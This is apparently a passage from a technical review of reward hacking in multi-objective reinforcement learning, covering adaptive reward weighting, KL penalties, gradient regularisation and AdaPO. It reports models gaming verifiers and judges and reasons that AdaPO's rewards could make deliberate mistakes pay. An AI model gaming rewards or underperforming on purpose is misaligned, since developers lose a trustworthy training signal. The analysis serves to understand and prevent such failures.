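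The experiments also give little evidence about which of the three factors matters. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 60.7% to between 56.2% and 57.1%. But accuracy also fell to 57.4% when Yuan and colleagues kept the full rule and changed only the initial weights, which affect just the first update. These are single runs, and a third of the average comes from a benchmark of 30 problems, so a difference of three or four points could be chance. The 23-point gap between AMRP and equal weights under GRPO is very unlikely to be chance.

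### Variance as a signal

*DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to objectives whose rewards vary more within a group of responses, on the view that small variations are mostly noise. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is highest when half the responses earn it and zero when all or none do, so a format reward that every response earns gets no weight.

*DVAO* reports a better balance of accuracy, length and format than fixed combinations on benchmarks for mathematical reasoning and tool use. Using the spread of rewards to set the weights has an obvious weakness on hard questions. If one of eight responses is correct and four follow the format, the format reward has more than twice the variance of the correctness reward and gets the larger weight, even though correctness needs more improvement. A wide spread can also come from noise in the reward itself, as in a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues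 where the noisiest of three rewards dominated training.

### Covariance and the interference study

A high variance shows that responses differ on an objective, but not whether the current update will improve it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use covariance to estimate whether it will. They first measured how often training on several objectives harms one of them, using text-only models and ten weighting methods, including their own. On mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and in each of these accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved.

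The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Eighteen of the 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the newer Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished at 53.5% accuracy when Lu and Jiang trained it on accuracy alone and at 35.9% when they used a fixed sum of all three rewards, so unstable training does not explain most of the decline.

They show that, for a small enough update,

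change in the average of rₘ ≈ η·Cov(rₘ, R),

where η is the size of the update and the covariance is taken over responses to the same question and then averaged over questions. Objective m improves if responses with a high total R also tend to have a high rₘ. When easy objectives dominate the total, a harder one can end up with a covariance near zero or below it.

Their rule, COVER, monitors the covariance between each reward and the advantage that training actually uses, including the effect of clipping. It smooths this value over time into c̄ₘ and compares it with a target c*ₘ:

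ln wₘ ← ln wₘ + a·max(0, c*ₘ − c̄ₘ)

The rule raises an objective's weight while the covariance is below its target and otherwise leaves the weight unchanged. The constant a sets how fast the weight rises. An objective's share of the total weight still falls when another objective's weight rises.

With an accuracy target of 0.40, Qwen2.5-1.5B finished at 43.5% accuracy, compared with 35.8% with fixed weights, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak, instead of 14.9. In a programming task, COVER reduced a similar drop from 14.1 to 9.0 points, but the outputs were somewhat less concise.

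However, the targets that worked were higher than the smoothed covariance for accuracy, which normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16. A target of 0.15, within that range, gave 35.1% accuracy, no better than fixed weights. With targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the rule raised the weight of accuracy at every step. With a target of 0.40, that weight ended at 74% of the total. COVER then behaved much like a schedule that steadily increases one weight. A preset schedule of that kind might have done as well, but the main comparisons do not include one.

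The signal can also fail to show a decline. Accuracy in mathematics fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that their law describes only one small update. The example from *Multi-Reward Hacking* suggests another reason. Suppose the policy chooses a bare guess half the time and a worked solution half the time, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 as before. The covariance between correctness and the unweighted total is +0.07, even though training moves the policy towards guessing. It is positive because guesses that happen to be right have a higher total than guesses that happen to be wrong. But the model can choose only whether to guess or solve, and when each action is represented by its average correctness and average total, the covariance is −0.02.

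### Rules that compare gradients

Each objective has a gradient, which points in the direction of parameter change that raises the objective fastest. The gradient's length measures how strongly the objective responds to that change. If the gradients of two objectives point in opposite directions, improving one objective makes the other worse.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use this information to set weights for text-only models. Writing gᵢ for the gradient of objective i, they compute

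Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

and multiply each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is now the step size for the weights and μ a constant that restrains them. They then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The product Iᵢ is large when an objective has a long gradient of its own and when improving it also improves the others.

In mathematics training with Qwen3-8B, the weight of conciseness quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Under GRPO, the rule averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per response, while three fixed weightings gave 83.0 to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. These figures are averages over the checkpoints in a run that no other checkpoint beat on every objective. The large improvement in length is in doubt, because in another experiment in the same paper a fixed weighting with a constant learning rate reached 83.7% accuracy, also with 650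 tokens. Under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the rule had a bigger advantage in accuracy, with 80.2% compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weighting.

The rule can fail when an easy objective conflicts with a hard one. Suppose the easy objective has a gradient of length 2 and the hard one has a gradient of length 1 in the opposite direction. Then I is 4 − 2 = 2 for the easy objective and 1 − 2 = −1 for the hard one, so the rule shifts weight towards the easy objective, which already dominates the update. Lu and colleagues prove that the weights stay within bounds if the step size shrinks fast enough, but this doesn't ensure that the weights move in a useful direction.

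*APEX* (2026) adds protection against conflict, this time for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It trains on four rewards, for legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion, and aesthetics. Each objective gets a priority Ψₖ, the product of three factors:

learning potential: the length of gₖ divided by the summed lengths of all gradients

conflict: 1 + the average of min(0, cos φ) over the other objectives

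need: 1 + max(0, (Uₖ − Rₖ)/Uₖ)

The angle between two gradients is φ, so cos φ is −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rₖ is the current average reward, and Uₖ is an estimate of the best achievable average reward. The weights are exp(Ψₖ)/Σⱼ exp(Ψⱼ), so they are all positive. *APEX* also standardises each reward separately, then standardises the weighted sum within the group so that changing the weights doesn't change the size of the update.

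| Training | Text accuracy | Human preference | Low distortion | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| equal and fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

APEX gave up some accuracy in rendering text and improved the other three scores. The adaptive weights may have contributed little to this. If the text objective's gradient is twice as long as each of the others and no conflicts arise, the formula applied to scores from early in training gives text a weight of 0.33 and the others 0.22 or 0.23. These weights are nearly equal, and the largest goes to text, which had dominated under fixed weights. Separate standardisation is a more likely source of the balance. When *APEX* removed both stages of standardisation and kept the adaptive weights, the three visual scores stagnated. It did not test standardised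 rewards with fixed weights, so the benefit of adapting the weights remains uncertain.

Removing any one of the three factors lowered a combined measure of progress by 10 to 15%, though each variant was run only once. When the weights depended only on learning potential, measured by gradient length, the model's divergence from the reference model spiked, so using this factor alone seems risky.

The conflict factor has a weakness when several easy rewards agree with each other. Suppose format and brevity have compatible gradients, and each has a cosine of −0.5 with correctness. The conflict factor is then 0.5 for correctness and 0.75 for each of the others, so correctness gets the biggest penalty because it conflicts with two objectives while the others conflict with only one.

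### Rewarding progress across objectives

The second rule of Lu and colleagues leaves the developer's weights as they are and multiplies the whole reward by a factor that depends on recent progress. It measures progress by hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of all score combinations that at least one checkpoint so far has matched or beaten. The factor is

0.5 + 1.5·tanh(increase in hypervolume),

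so it lies between 0.5 and 2.

Suppose the only checkpoint so far scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.5 for conciseness, which covers an area of 0.30. A new checkpoint that scores 0.5 and 0.7 adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the area, and the factor becomes 0.65. A checkpoint that instead scores 0.2 and the maximum of 1.0 also adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and gives the same factor, so it counts as equal progress even though accuracy has fallen by two thirds.

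Under GRPO the factor should have almost no effect, because group standardisation cancels it, so the GRPO results give a rough measure of chance variation. With weights that favoured accuracy, the rule appeared to improve all three objectives, and accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. Under REINFORCE the rule improved all three objectives for two of three weightings, but the gains were similar in size to the changes under GRPO, so the evidence for the rule is weak.

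### Whether a model can influence its own weights

Unless the weights follow a fixed timetable, they depend on the model's own responses. A model that kept formatting its responses poorly would therefore keep AMRP's weight on format high, but training does not directly reward this. All responses in a group share the same weights, so a badly formatted response scores lower than better-formatted ones, and the update makes it less likely. The response gets no credit for any effect on later weights. In self-correction, the reward for the correction did reinforce the deliberate mistake, because both were in the same trajectory.

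DVAO links the weights more closely to the model's responses because it computes them from each group of responses. If only one response in a group keeps the format, it raises the variance of the format reward, which can increase the weight of the objective on which that response does well. AdaPO also ties rewards closely to the model's mistakes, since it sets them from the model's error rate. None of the experiments described here was designed to detect a model manipulating its objective weights, so their results can't rule it out.

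A more immediate problem is that these rules measure proxy rewards. If a model learns to satisfy a faulty verifier, its score rises and AMRP moves weight to other objectives, even though the model's ability hasn't improved. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

In one experiment with AMRP, two text-only models were trained to answer questions with citations, using an automatic check of the answers' claims as the correctness reward. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness was 14.8% with fixed weights and 65.3% with AMRP, while Qwen3-4B's was 18.0% and 23.5%. The same check supplied both the training reward and the final score, so Llama may have become much better at answering, or it may have learned what the check accepts. Only an independent judge could distinguish the two.

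### Tests against an easy reward

AMRP was tested with auxiliary rewards for format and length, which even a wrong answer can earn. Fixed weights failed badly in this test. But the auxiliary rewards were largely compatible with correctness, because a correct solution can keep the format and usually fits into 2,800 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also solved more than half of the test problems before training. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the problems were much harder for the model and the length limit was far tighter. Yuan and colleagues leave strongly conflicting rewards to future work.

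AMRP could even make matters worse with the other auxiliary reward in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, which was given for any negative final answer, because it would treat this reward as the lagging objective. Qwen3-4B's starting averages were 0.005 for negative answers and 0.049 for correctness. With these averages, and no change yet in either, the formula gives weights of 1.48 and 0.52, so a negative answer would at first be rewarded almost three times as much as a correct one. The weight on negative answers would fall as they became common, but under GRPO that would not help in groups without a correct answer.

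The interference study is a harder test of the other rules for text-only models, because a model can easily earn the study's conciseness reward without solving anything. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on conciseness alone, its accuracy ended at zero. They also tested the gradient-based rule of Lu and colleagues, and accuracy fell at least ten points from its peak on both small Qwen2.5 models. With COVER, it fell 4 points on one of these models and 12 on the other.

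On a summarisation task, COVER neither prevented nor reversed a collapse in the summaries. They shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while their faithfulness score rose. Such a short summary has little room for a false statement, so the model could easily earn the faithfulness reward. Lu and Jiang conclude that COVER works best when an objective declines gradually, which gives the weights time to respond.

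*APEX* is not a comparable test for multimodal models, because even its fixed weights raised all four scores above their starting levels. The video editor did exploit an easy reward, and the remedy was to reduce that reward's weight to zero. Gating has a similar effect on wrong answers, but the main comparisons for AMRP and COVER are with fixed sums and other weighting rules, not a gate.

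## What a fixed KL penalty prevents and what it costs

Adaptive weights change which responses get the highest reward, whereas a KL penalty leaves the rewards as they are and penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. Because the penalty works without knowledge of which reward is faulty, developers can use it against exploits they did not foresee, but it also holds back useful changes.

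### The optimum under the penalty

Suppose the coefficient β stays fixed and the model can represent any distribution over outputs. Training then maximises

Σ π(o)·R(o) − β·Σ π(o)·log(π(o)/π₀(o)).

To find the best policy, define

π*(o) = π₀(o)·exp(R(o)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(o)·exp(R(o)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(o) = β·log(π*(o)/π₀(o)) + β·log Z. Putting this in place of R(o) turns the objective into

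β·log Z − β·D(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and D is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. It gives each output its reference probability times exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while every other output is legitimate and earns 0.5. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the exploit rise from 0.001/0.999 by a factor of exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is 148, and the exploit's probability rises to about 13%. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 22,000, and the probability rises to 96%.

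| β | Final share of an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 | Final share of an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.04 | 99.6% | 21% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An exploit with probability p under the reference model receives more than half of the probability once its lead in reward exceeds β·log((1−p)/p). For p = 0.001 this threshold is 6.9β, or about 0.28 at β = 0.04. The threshold grows only logarithmically as p falls, so an exploit a thousand times rarer needs about twice the lead.

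The penalty therefore limits how far a rare exploit spreads, but it does not correct the reward. A coefficient strong enough to hold back the exploit would also hold back an equally rare correct solution with the same reward. If the output with a reference probability of 0.001 were a new and correct solution, its probability would still end at 13% or 96%.

These figures assume raw rewards, and GRPO's standardisation makes the penalty much weaker. When there are only two reward levels, standardisation cancels the size of the exploit's reward lead, just as it cancels the size of a small bonus. Let q be the exploit's current probability and k the number of responses in a group of eight that use the exploit. The advantages push the exploit's log-odds up with a force equal to the average of √(k(8−k))/8 over groups. An exactly computed penalty pulls the log-odds back with a force of β·q(1−q) times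 the distance they have moved from the reference model. The two forces balance when that distance is between 1.86/β and 2.65/β, depending on q.

At β = 0.1 that is a shift of at least 18.6, compared with 5 in the example with raw rewards, so the exploit ends above 99.9%. Keeping it to 13% would require a β of about 0.45. This may help explain why coefficients of 0.04 and 0.01 did not stop the hacking in the translation experiments of *MO-GRPO* and the brevity experiments of *Multi-Reward Hacking*. However, the calculation describes where training ends if it runs long enough, and a real run may stop well before that.

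### When a wrong answer earns full marks

If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, they earn the same reward as right answers. The optimal policy then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives right answers 30% of the time, wrong answers that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers 60% of the time. With a small β, the rejected answers almost disappear, leaving about 75% right answers and 25% accepted wrong ones.

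*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compared this prediction with actual training. The experiment used a text-only transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits, a setup small enough that the probability of every possible answer can be computed. For each of the 64 questions, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the accepted wrong answer had on average 12.8% of the two accepted answers' combined probability.

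When each question had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. The questions share the model's parameters, so training on the 63 questions where a particular wrong answer is rejected also makes it less likely on the one where it is accepted. With a KL penalty of β = 0.3, the share stayed at its starting level and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%.

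In contrast, the penalty can be useful when every question accepts the same wrong answer. When all 64 questions did so, the model had no training signal to avoid that answer, and its share rose by 66 percentage points under GRPO. Staying near the reference model's mixture would have been much better. A KL penalty helps here only if the reference model is less prone to the exploit than the model would be after training without the penalty.

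The experiment isolates the mechanism well, but Li, Pandey and Chen planted the wrong answers during earlier supervised training, and their model's answers are only two digits long. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a large multimodal model.

### Over-optimisation and heavy-tailed errors

The idea behind the penalty is that a proxy reward is most reliable on outputs like those the model already produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reliability changes with distance in text-only models. A reward model with six billion parameters took the place of human judges, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences served as proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the large model's score followed

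score = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The score rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for instance, the peak comes at a divergence of 20, and at 148 the model is no better than when it started.

A KL penalty did not raise this curve. At any given divergence, runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without it, but the same score from the large model. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping can still help a developer who cannot measure the true reward and so does not know when to stop. But the stopping point then depends on β, which the developer has to choose without knowing where the true reward peaks.

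The best stopping point also depends on the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound on performance for a given KL budget when the proxy is learned from a limited number of preference comparisons. Their scaling law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences.

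The penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward's error, meaning its difference from the true value, is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its true value stays about the same as the reference model's.

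Suppose the chance of a reward error above x is 1/x³. One output in a million then has an error above 100. A policy that raises this share to one in a hundred gains about 1.5 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Only one output in a trillion has an error above 10,000. Raising that share to one in ten thousand gains the same 1.5, but at a divergence of only 0.0017. By favoring outputs with even larger errors, the policy can get the same gain with arbitrarily little divergence. Nearly all of its outputs stay the same, so they are no better than before.

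If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, lowering β increases the true value without limit, provided it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the rewards were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

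Heavy tails are probably not the main problem for the multimodal models discussed here. Many of their rewards are 0 or 1, and bounded rewards rule out this failure. GRPO also limits a response's advantage to 2.65 in a group of eight, however large its reward, so an extreme output can get no more advantage than a moderately good one.

The assumption that reward errors are independent of the true value is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. A verifier that accepts wrong answers errs only when the answer is wrong, so its error depends closely on the true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced it.

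### Training runs with and without the penalty

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, which they illustrate with a plot of the format reward. A coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent the collapse. With that penalty, the 2B model's average score on a test of spatial reasoning rose from 23.3 to 35.4.

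A penalty this small is too weak to make the optimum safe. At β = 0.0001, an exploit with a reference probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would still dominate with a raw reward lead of about 0.023. The penalty more likely stabilised training, for example by pulling the model back towards the reference model when all responses in a group earn the same reward. Liao and colleagues suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to their task.

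The KL penalty did not stop reward hacking in Liao and colleagues' experiments. When the prompt asked the model to write down what it observed before answering, some responses kept a valid format but left out the observation. After they added a reward for length, the model lengthened its responses by adding more of the required tags instead of describing the video.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with rewards such as GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt. When trained on GenEval alone, the models often drew the right objects but simplified the background or left it out. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once runs with and without it had reached similar rewards, their pictures showed similar hacking.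 This fits the earlier finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, though the evidence is suggestive at best because Liang and colleagues compared the pictures by eye and gave no measurements.

Adding the aesthetic reward HPS brought back richer backgrounds. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with equal weights on GenEval, HPS and a third reward for matching the prompt, its GenEval score rose from 0.201 to 0.924, compared with 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone. Its HPS score rose from 0.175 to 0.313. Training maximised these same rewards, so the higher scores cannot rule out hacking. Liang and colleagues report that the second reward reduced and delayed hacking, but that shortcuts could still dominate if training continued long enough. They recommend stopping early even with several rewards.

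Delay alone can matter a lot in a run of limited length. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained text-only Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, rules checked the answer and the format. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored each response from 1 to 5 against the known answer. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

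| Training | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, models learned to confuse the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented tags. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell far below its starting level, but rose by 18 points when the penalty was used. This is the clearest case here of a KL penalty preventing severe reward hacking. Under the rule-based reward, where hacking was much milder, the penalty brought no gain and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points.

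### Gradient regularisation as an alternative

The last row of the table comes from a different remedy. Ackermann and colleagues do not limit how far the model moves from a reference model. They steer it away from places where a small change in the parameters makes a large difference to the reward, by maximising

J − γ·‖∇J‖².

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the regularisation.

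Ackermann and colleagues reason that exploits often depend on narrow tricks. If adding a few brackets makes a judge accept a wrong answer, two nearly identical responses get very different rewards although their true quality is the same. They prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the larger the proxy's error must be. The proof assumes that the true reward changes smoothly between similar outputs. The link between flat regions of parameter space and fewer such pairs also assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The experiments give the idea some support, since the gradient's length rose as the model began to hack the judge.

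At each step, the method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the shift, gives the direction in which the gradient's length grows fastest. The update includes a move in the opposite direction. In one setup, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

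Gradient regularisation gave the highest accuracy in all four columns. With the rule-based reward, the 0.5B model followed the format slightly less well than without regularisation but solved more problems, which is a useful trade-off when format is the easier objective. In a separate test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano rated the 3B model's responses above reference responses 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For the 1.5B model, gradient regularisation led the KL penalty by only 1.6 points.

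Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference model they repeatedly replaced with the current model. By the formula for the optimum, each replacement multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again. After i rounds the result is

π(o) ∝ π₀(o)·exp(i·R(o)/β),

which is also the optimum for the original reference model with a coefficient of β/i. If the optimum were all that mattered, a weaker fixed penalty would do just as well. It did not. On a summarisation task, a 1B model's win rate was 78.1% with replacements and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty, and lowering β did not close the gap. Their explanation is that training for longer against each reference model leads to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. The benefit was not universal, as a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better with replacements (82.0%) than without them (82.5%).

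Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat region can also be wrong. The outcome-only safety reward that Yao and colleagues studied accepts refusals in many wordings, so a model that refuses everything could be in a wide flat region, where small changes make little difference to the reward. Regularising the gradient would not move it out of that region.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to multimodal GRPO. The experiments used text-only models of up to about three billion parameters. The training algorithm did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the experiments do not test whether gradient regularisation helps when this division magnifies a small bonus.

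### What developers report

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a multimodal model trained with a variant of PPO and two KL coefficients. For general prompts, which a learned reward model scores, the coefficient is 0.00001, and its stated purpose is to reduce reward hacking. For prompts with answers that a verifier can check, it is 0, to leave the model more room to explore. Each batch contains both kinds of prompt, so the penalty varies within a batch according to the source of the reward.

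This division makes sense if verifiers are harder to exploit than reward models, but verifiers can be exploited too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites earlier text-only work by Lambert and colleagues in which a weak KL penalty led to reward hacking even though a program could check the required constraints. A coefficient of 0.00001 is also only a tenth of the one that stabilised the visual-spatial training, although the two are not strictly comparable because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards and on whether the algorithm standardises them.

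The developers of GLM-4.1V-Thinking and GLM-4.5V dropped the KL penalty altogether. According to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), KL divergence usually grows faster in models that process images than in text-only models, and suppressing this growth noticeably limited what the model learned. Ackermann and colleagues report that, among text-only models, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability.

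The GLM developers relied on better verifiers instead. In one run, they carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics questions but not those for some other image questions. The model learned to exploit the weak verifier for questions with several images. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising and benchmark scores in those subjects fell sharply, although their own verifier was sound. In another pilot experiment, a model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the judge accepted it. The developers responded with separate checks for each domain and recommend testing each verifier on the kinds of output it will score.

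## AdaPO: tying the reward and the KL penalty to the model's error rate

A fixed KL coefficient penalizes moving away from the reference model equally for every question. AdaPO, by Wang and colleagues, sets the coefficient separately for each question and for each of the model's two answers. Both the coefficient and the rewards depend on the share of the model's first answers that are wrong. The method aims to reward corrections on questions where the model still makes many mistakes, and to reward keeping right answers where it makes few.

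### One update, step by step

The model first answers a question eight times. After each answer it receives the prompt suggesting that there might be an error, and it writes a second answer. A verifier compares all 16 answers with the known solution, which sorts the eight trajectories into the types 0→1, 1→1, 1→0 and 0→0. The error rate is

P = (number of wrong first answers) / 8.

GRPO needs the eight samples anyway to compute advantages, so measuring P requires no extra generation.

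The adaptive reward model (ARM) then sets the rewards. Despite its name it is a formula, not a trained network. Every trajectory has a base reward of 1 if the second answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, to which ARM adds a term that depends on P:

R(0→1) = 1 + K₀₁(P − θ)

R(1→1) = 1 + K₁₁(P − θ)

R(1→0) = −1 + K₁₀P

R(0→0) = −1 + K₀₀P

The threshold θ separates questions on which the model should learn to correct itself from those on which it should learn to keep its answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues set θ to 0.6. The scaling factor K₀₁ is 1 and K₁₁ is −1, if the signs follow their description of the method. K₁₀ is 0.5 and K₀₀ is −0.5.

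The reward-aware dynamic KL rule turns the gap between the first two rewards into a separate KL coefficient for each answer:

β₁ = max(λ(R(0→1) − R(1→1)), 0) + β_base

β₂ = max(λ(R(1→1) − R(0→1)), 0) + β_base

Here λ is 0.01 and β_base is 0.001. β₁ weights the divergence of the first answer from the reference model, and β₂ weights that of the second answer, given the question and the first answer. Training standardises the eight rewards into advantages as usual, subtracts both penalties and updates the model.

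Suppose seven of the eight first answers are wrong, so P is 0.875, which is 0.275 above the threshold. The reward is then 1.275 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.725 for keeping a right one. The difference of 0.55 between these rewards raises β₁ to 0.01 × 0.55 + 0.001 = 0.0065, while β₂ stays at 0.001. If only two first answers are wrong, P is 0.25, which is 0.35 below the threshold. The reward is then 0.65 for a correction and 1.35 for keeping a right answer, so β₁ stays at 0.001 and β₂ rises to 0.008.

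| | P = 0.25 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.625 | P = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1 (corrected) | 0.650 | 0.900 | 1.025 | 1.275 |
| 1→1 (kept) | 1.350 | 1.100 | 0.975 | 0.725 |
| 1→0 (spoiled) | −0.875 | −0.750 | −0.688 | −0.563 |
| 0→0 (wrong throughout) | −1.125 | −1.250 | −1.313 | −1.438 |
| β₁ (first answer) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 |
| β₂ (second answer) | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With these settings, a right final answer always earns a positive reward, and a wrong one always earns a negative reward. A trajectory that starts with a right answer but ends with a wrong one earns P more than one that is wrong throughout. Wang and colleagues reduce the penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one on hard questions, because a heavy penalty might discourage the model from producing right answers to those questions at all.

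Suppose the model gets seven of eight first answers wrong (P = 0.875), then corrects one of them and keeps its one right answer. The correction gets an advantage of 1.98, the kept answer 1.46, and each of the six remaining failures −0.57. With equal rewards for corrections and kept answers, and no dynamic terms, both successes would get 1.73. ARM therefore shifts some credit from the kept answer to the correction, while still strongly rewarding the kept answer.

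In the second group, P is 0.25. The model corrects one wrong answer and leaves the other wrong, keeps five right answers, and changes one right answer to a wrong one. Each kept right answer gets 0.68, the answer that became wrong gets −1.56, and the one that stayed wrong gets −1.81. The correction gets −0.03, but it would have got 0.58 if corrections and kept right answers earned equal rewards. On an easy question like this one, ARM does not penalise corrections much, but it stops reinforcing them.

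### Two scaling factors with the wrong signs

The August 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues is inconsistent about the most important setting. Its text requires K₀₁ to be zero or positive and K₁₁ to be zero or negative, but its hyperparameter table gives −1 for K₀₁ and 1 for K₁₁. The version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 has the same signs in its text but omits the table, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Its overview diagram shows an example with an error rate of 0.5 and changes of 0.1 and 0.25 to the base rewards, which matches factors of magnitude 1 and 0.5.

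Using the table's signs would reverse the method's effect. On the hard question (P = 0.875), a correction would earn 0.725 and a kept answer 1.275, while on the easy question (P = 0.25), a correction would earn 1.35 and a kept answer 0.65. The model would then earn most for correcting mistakes on questions it usually answers correctly, where it could most easily make a mistake on purpose. The KL coefficients would follow the reversed gap between the two rewards, with β₁ at 0.008 on the easy question and β₂ at 0.0065 on the hard one.

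The error is probably in the table. Everywhere else in both versions, corrections earn more above the threshold, and the table's signs would be harmless if the code computes θ − P instead of P − θ. AdaPO's first answers also became slightly more accurate on average, which would be surprising if training had rewarded mistakes on easy questions. Still, anyone who uses the table's values in the published formula will train a model with the opposite incentives.

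### Whether a deliberate mistake still pays

Wang and colleagues do not analyse how a model could exploit ARM, so the following is an inference from their formulas and settings.

If the model revises so well that its second answer to a question is always right, each group contains only corrected mistakes and right answers that it kept, and only ARM distinguishes them. A corrected mistake earns more than a right first answer when P is above the threshold, and less when P is below it. Because P is the share of mistakes, making more of them raises P and moves the question further into the range where mistakes earn more.

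A fixed reward for corrections gave the model the same incentive to err on every question. AdaPO improves on this by removing the incentive from questions the model usually answers correctly. If a model errs on 5% of its first answers, a group of eight contains the five mistakes needed to cross the threshold only about once in 65,000 groups. In nearly all the other groups that contain a mistake, the mistake gets a negative advantage.

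The risk arises on questions where the model starts out making many genuine mistakes. Suppose it answers a geometry question wrongly 75% of the time, and training teaches it to correct those mistakes before it learns to avoid them. Once it corrects nearly all of them, it probably knows enough to answer correctly at once, but the rewards now favour starting with the mistake. If its first answers improve quickly enough compared with its corrections, P falls below the threshold and the rewards favour answering correctly the first time.

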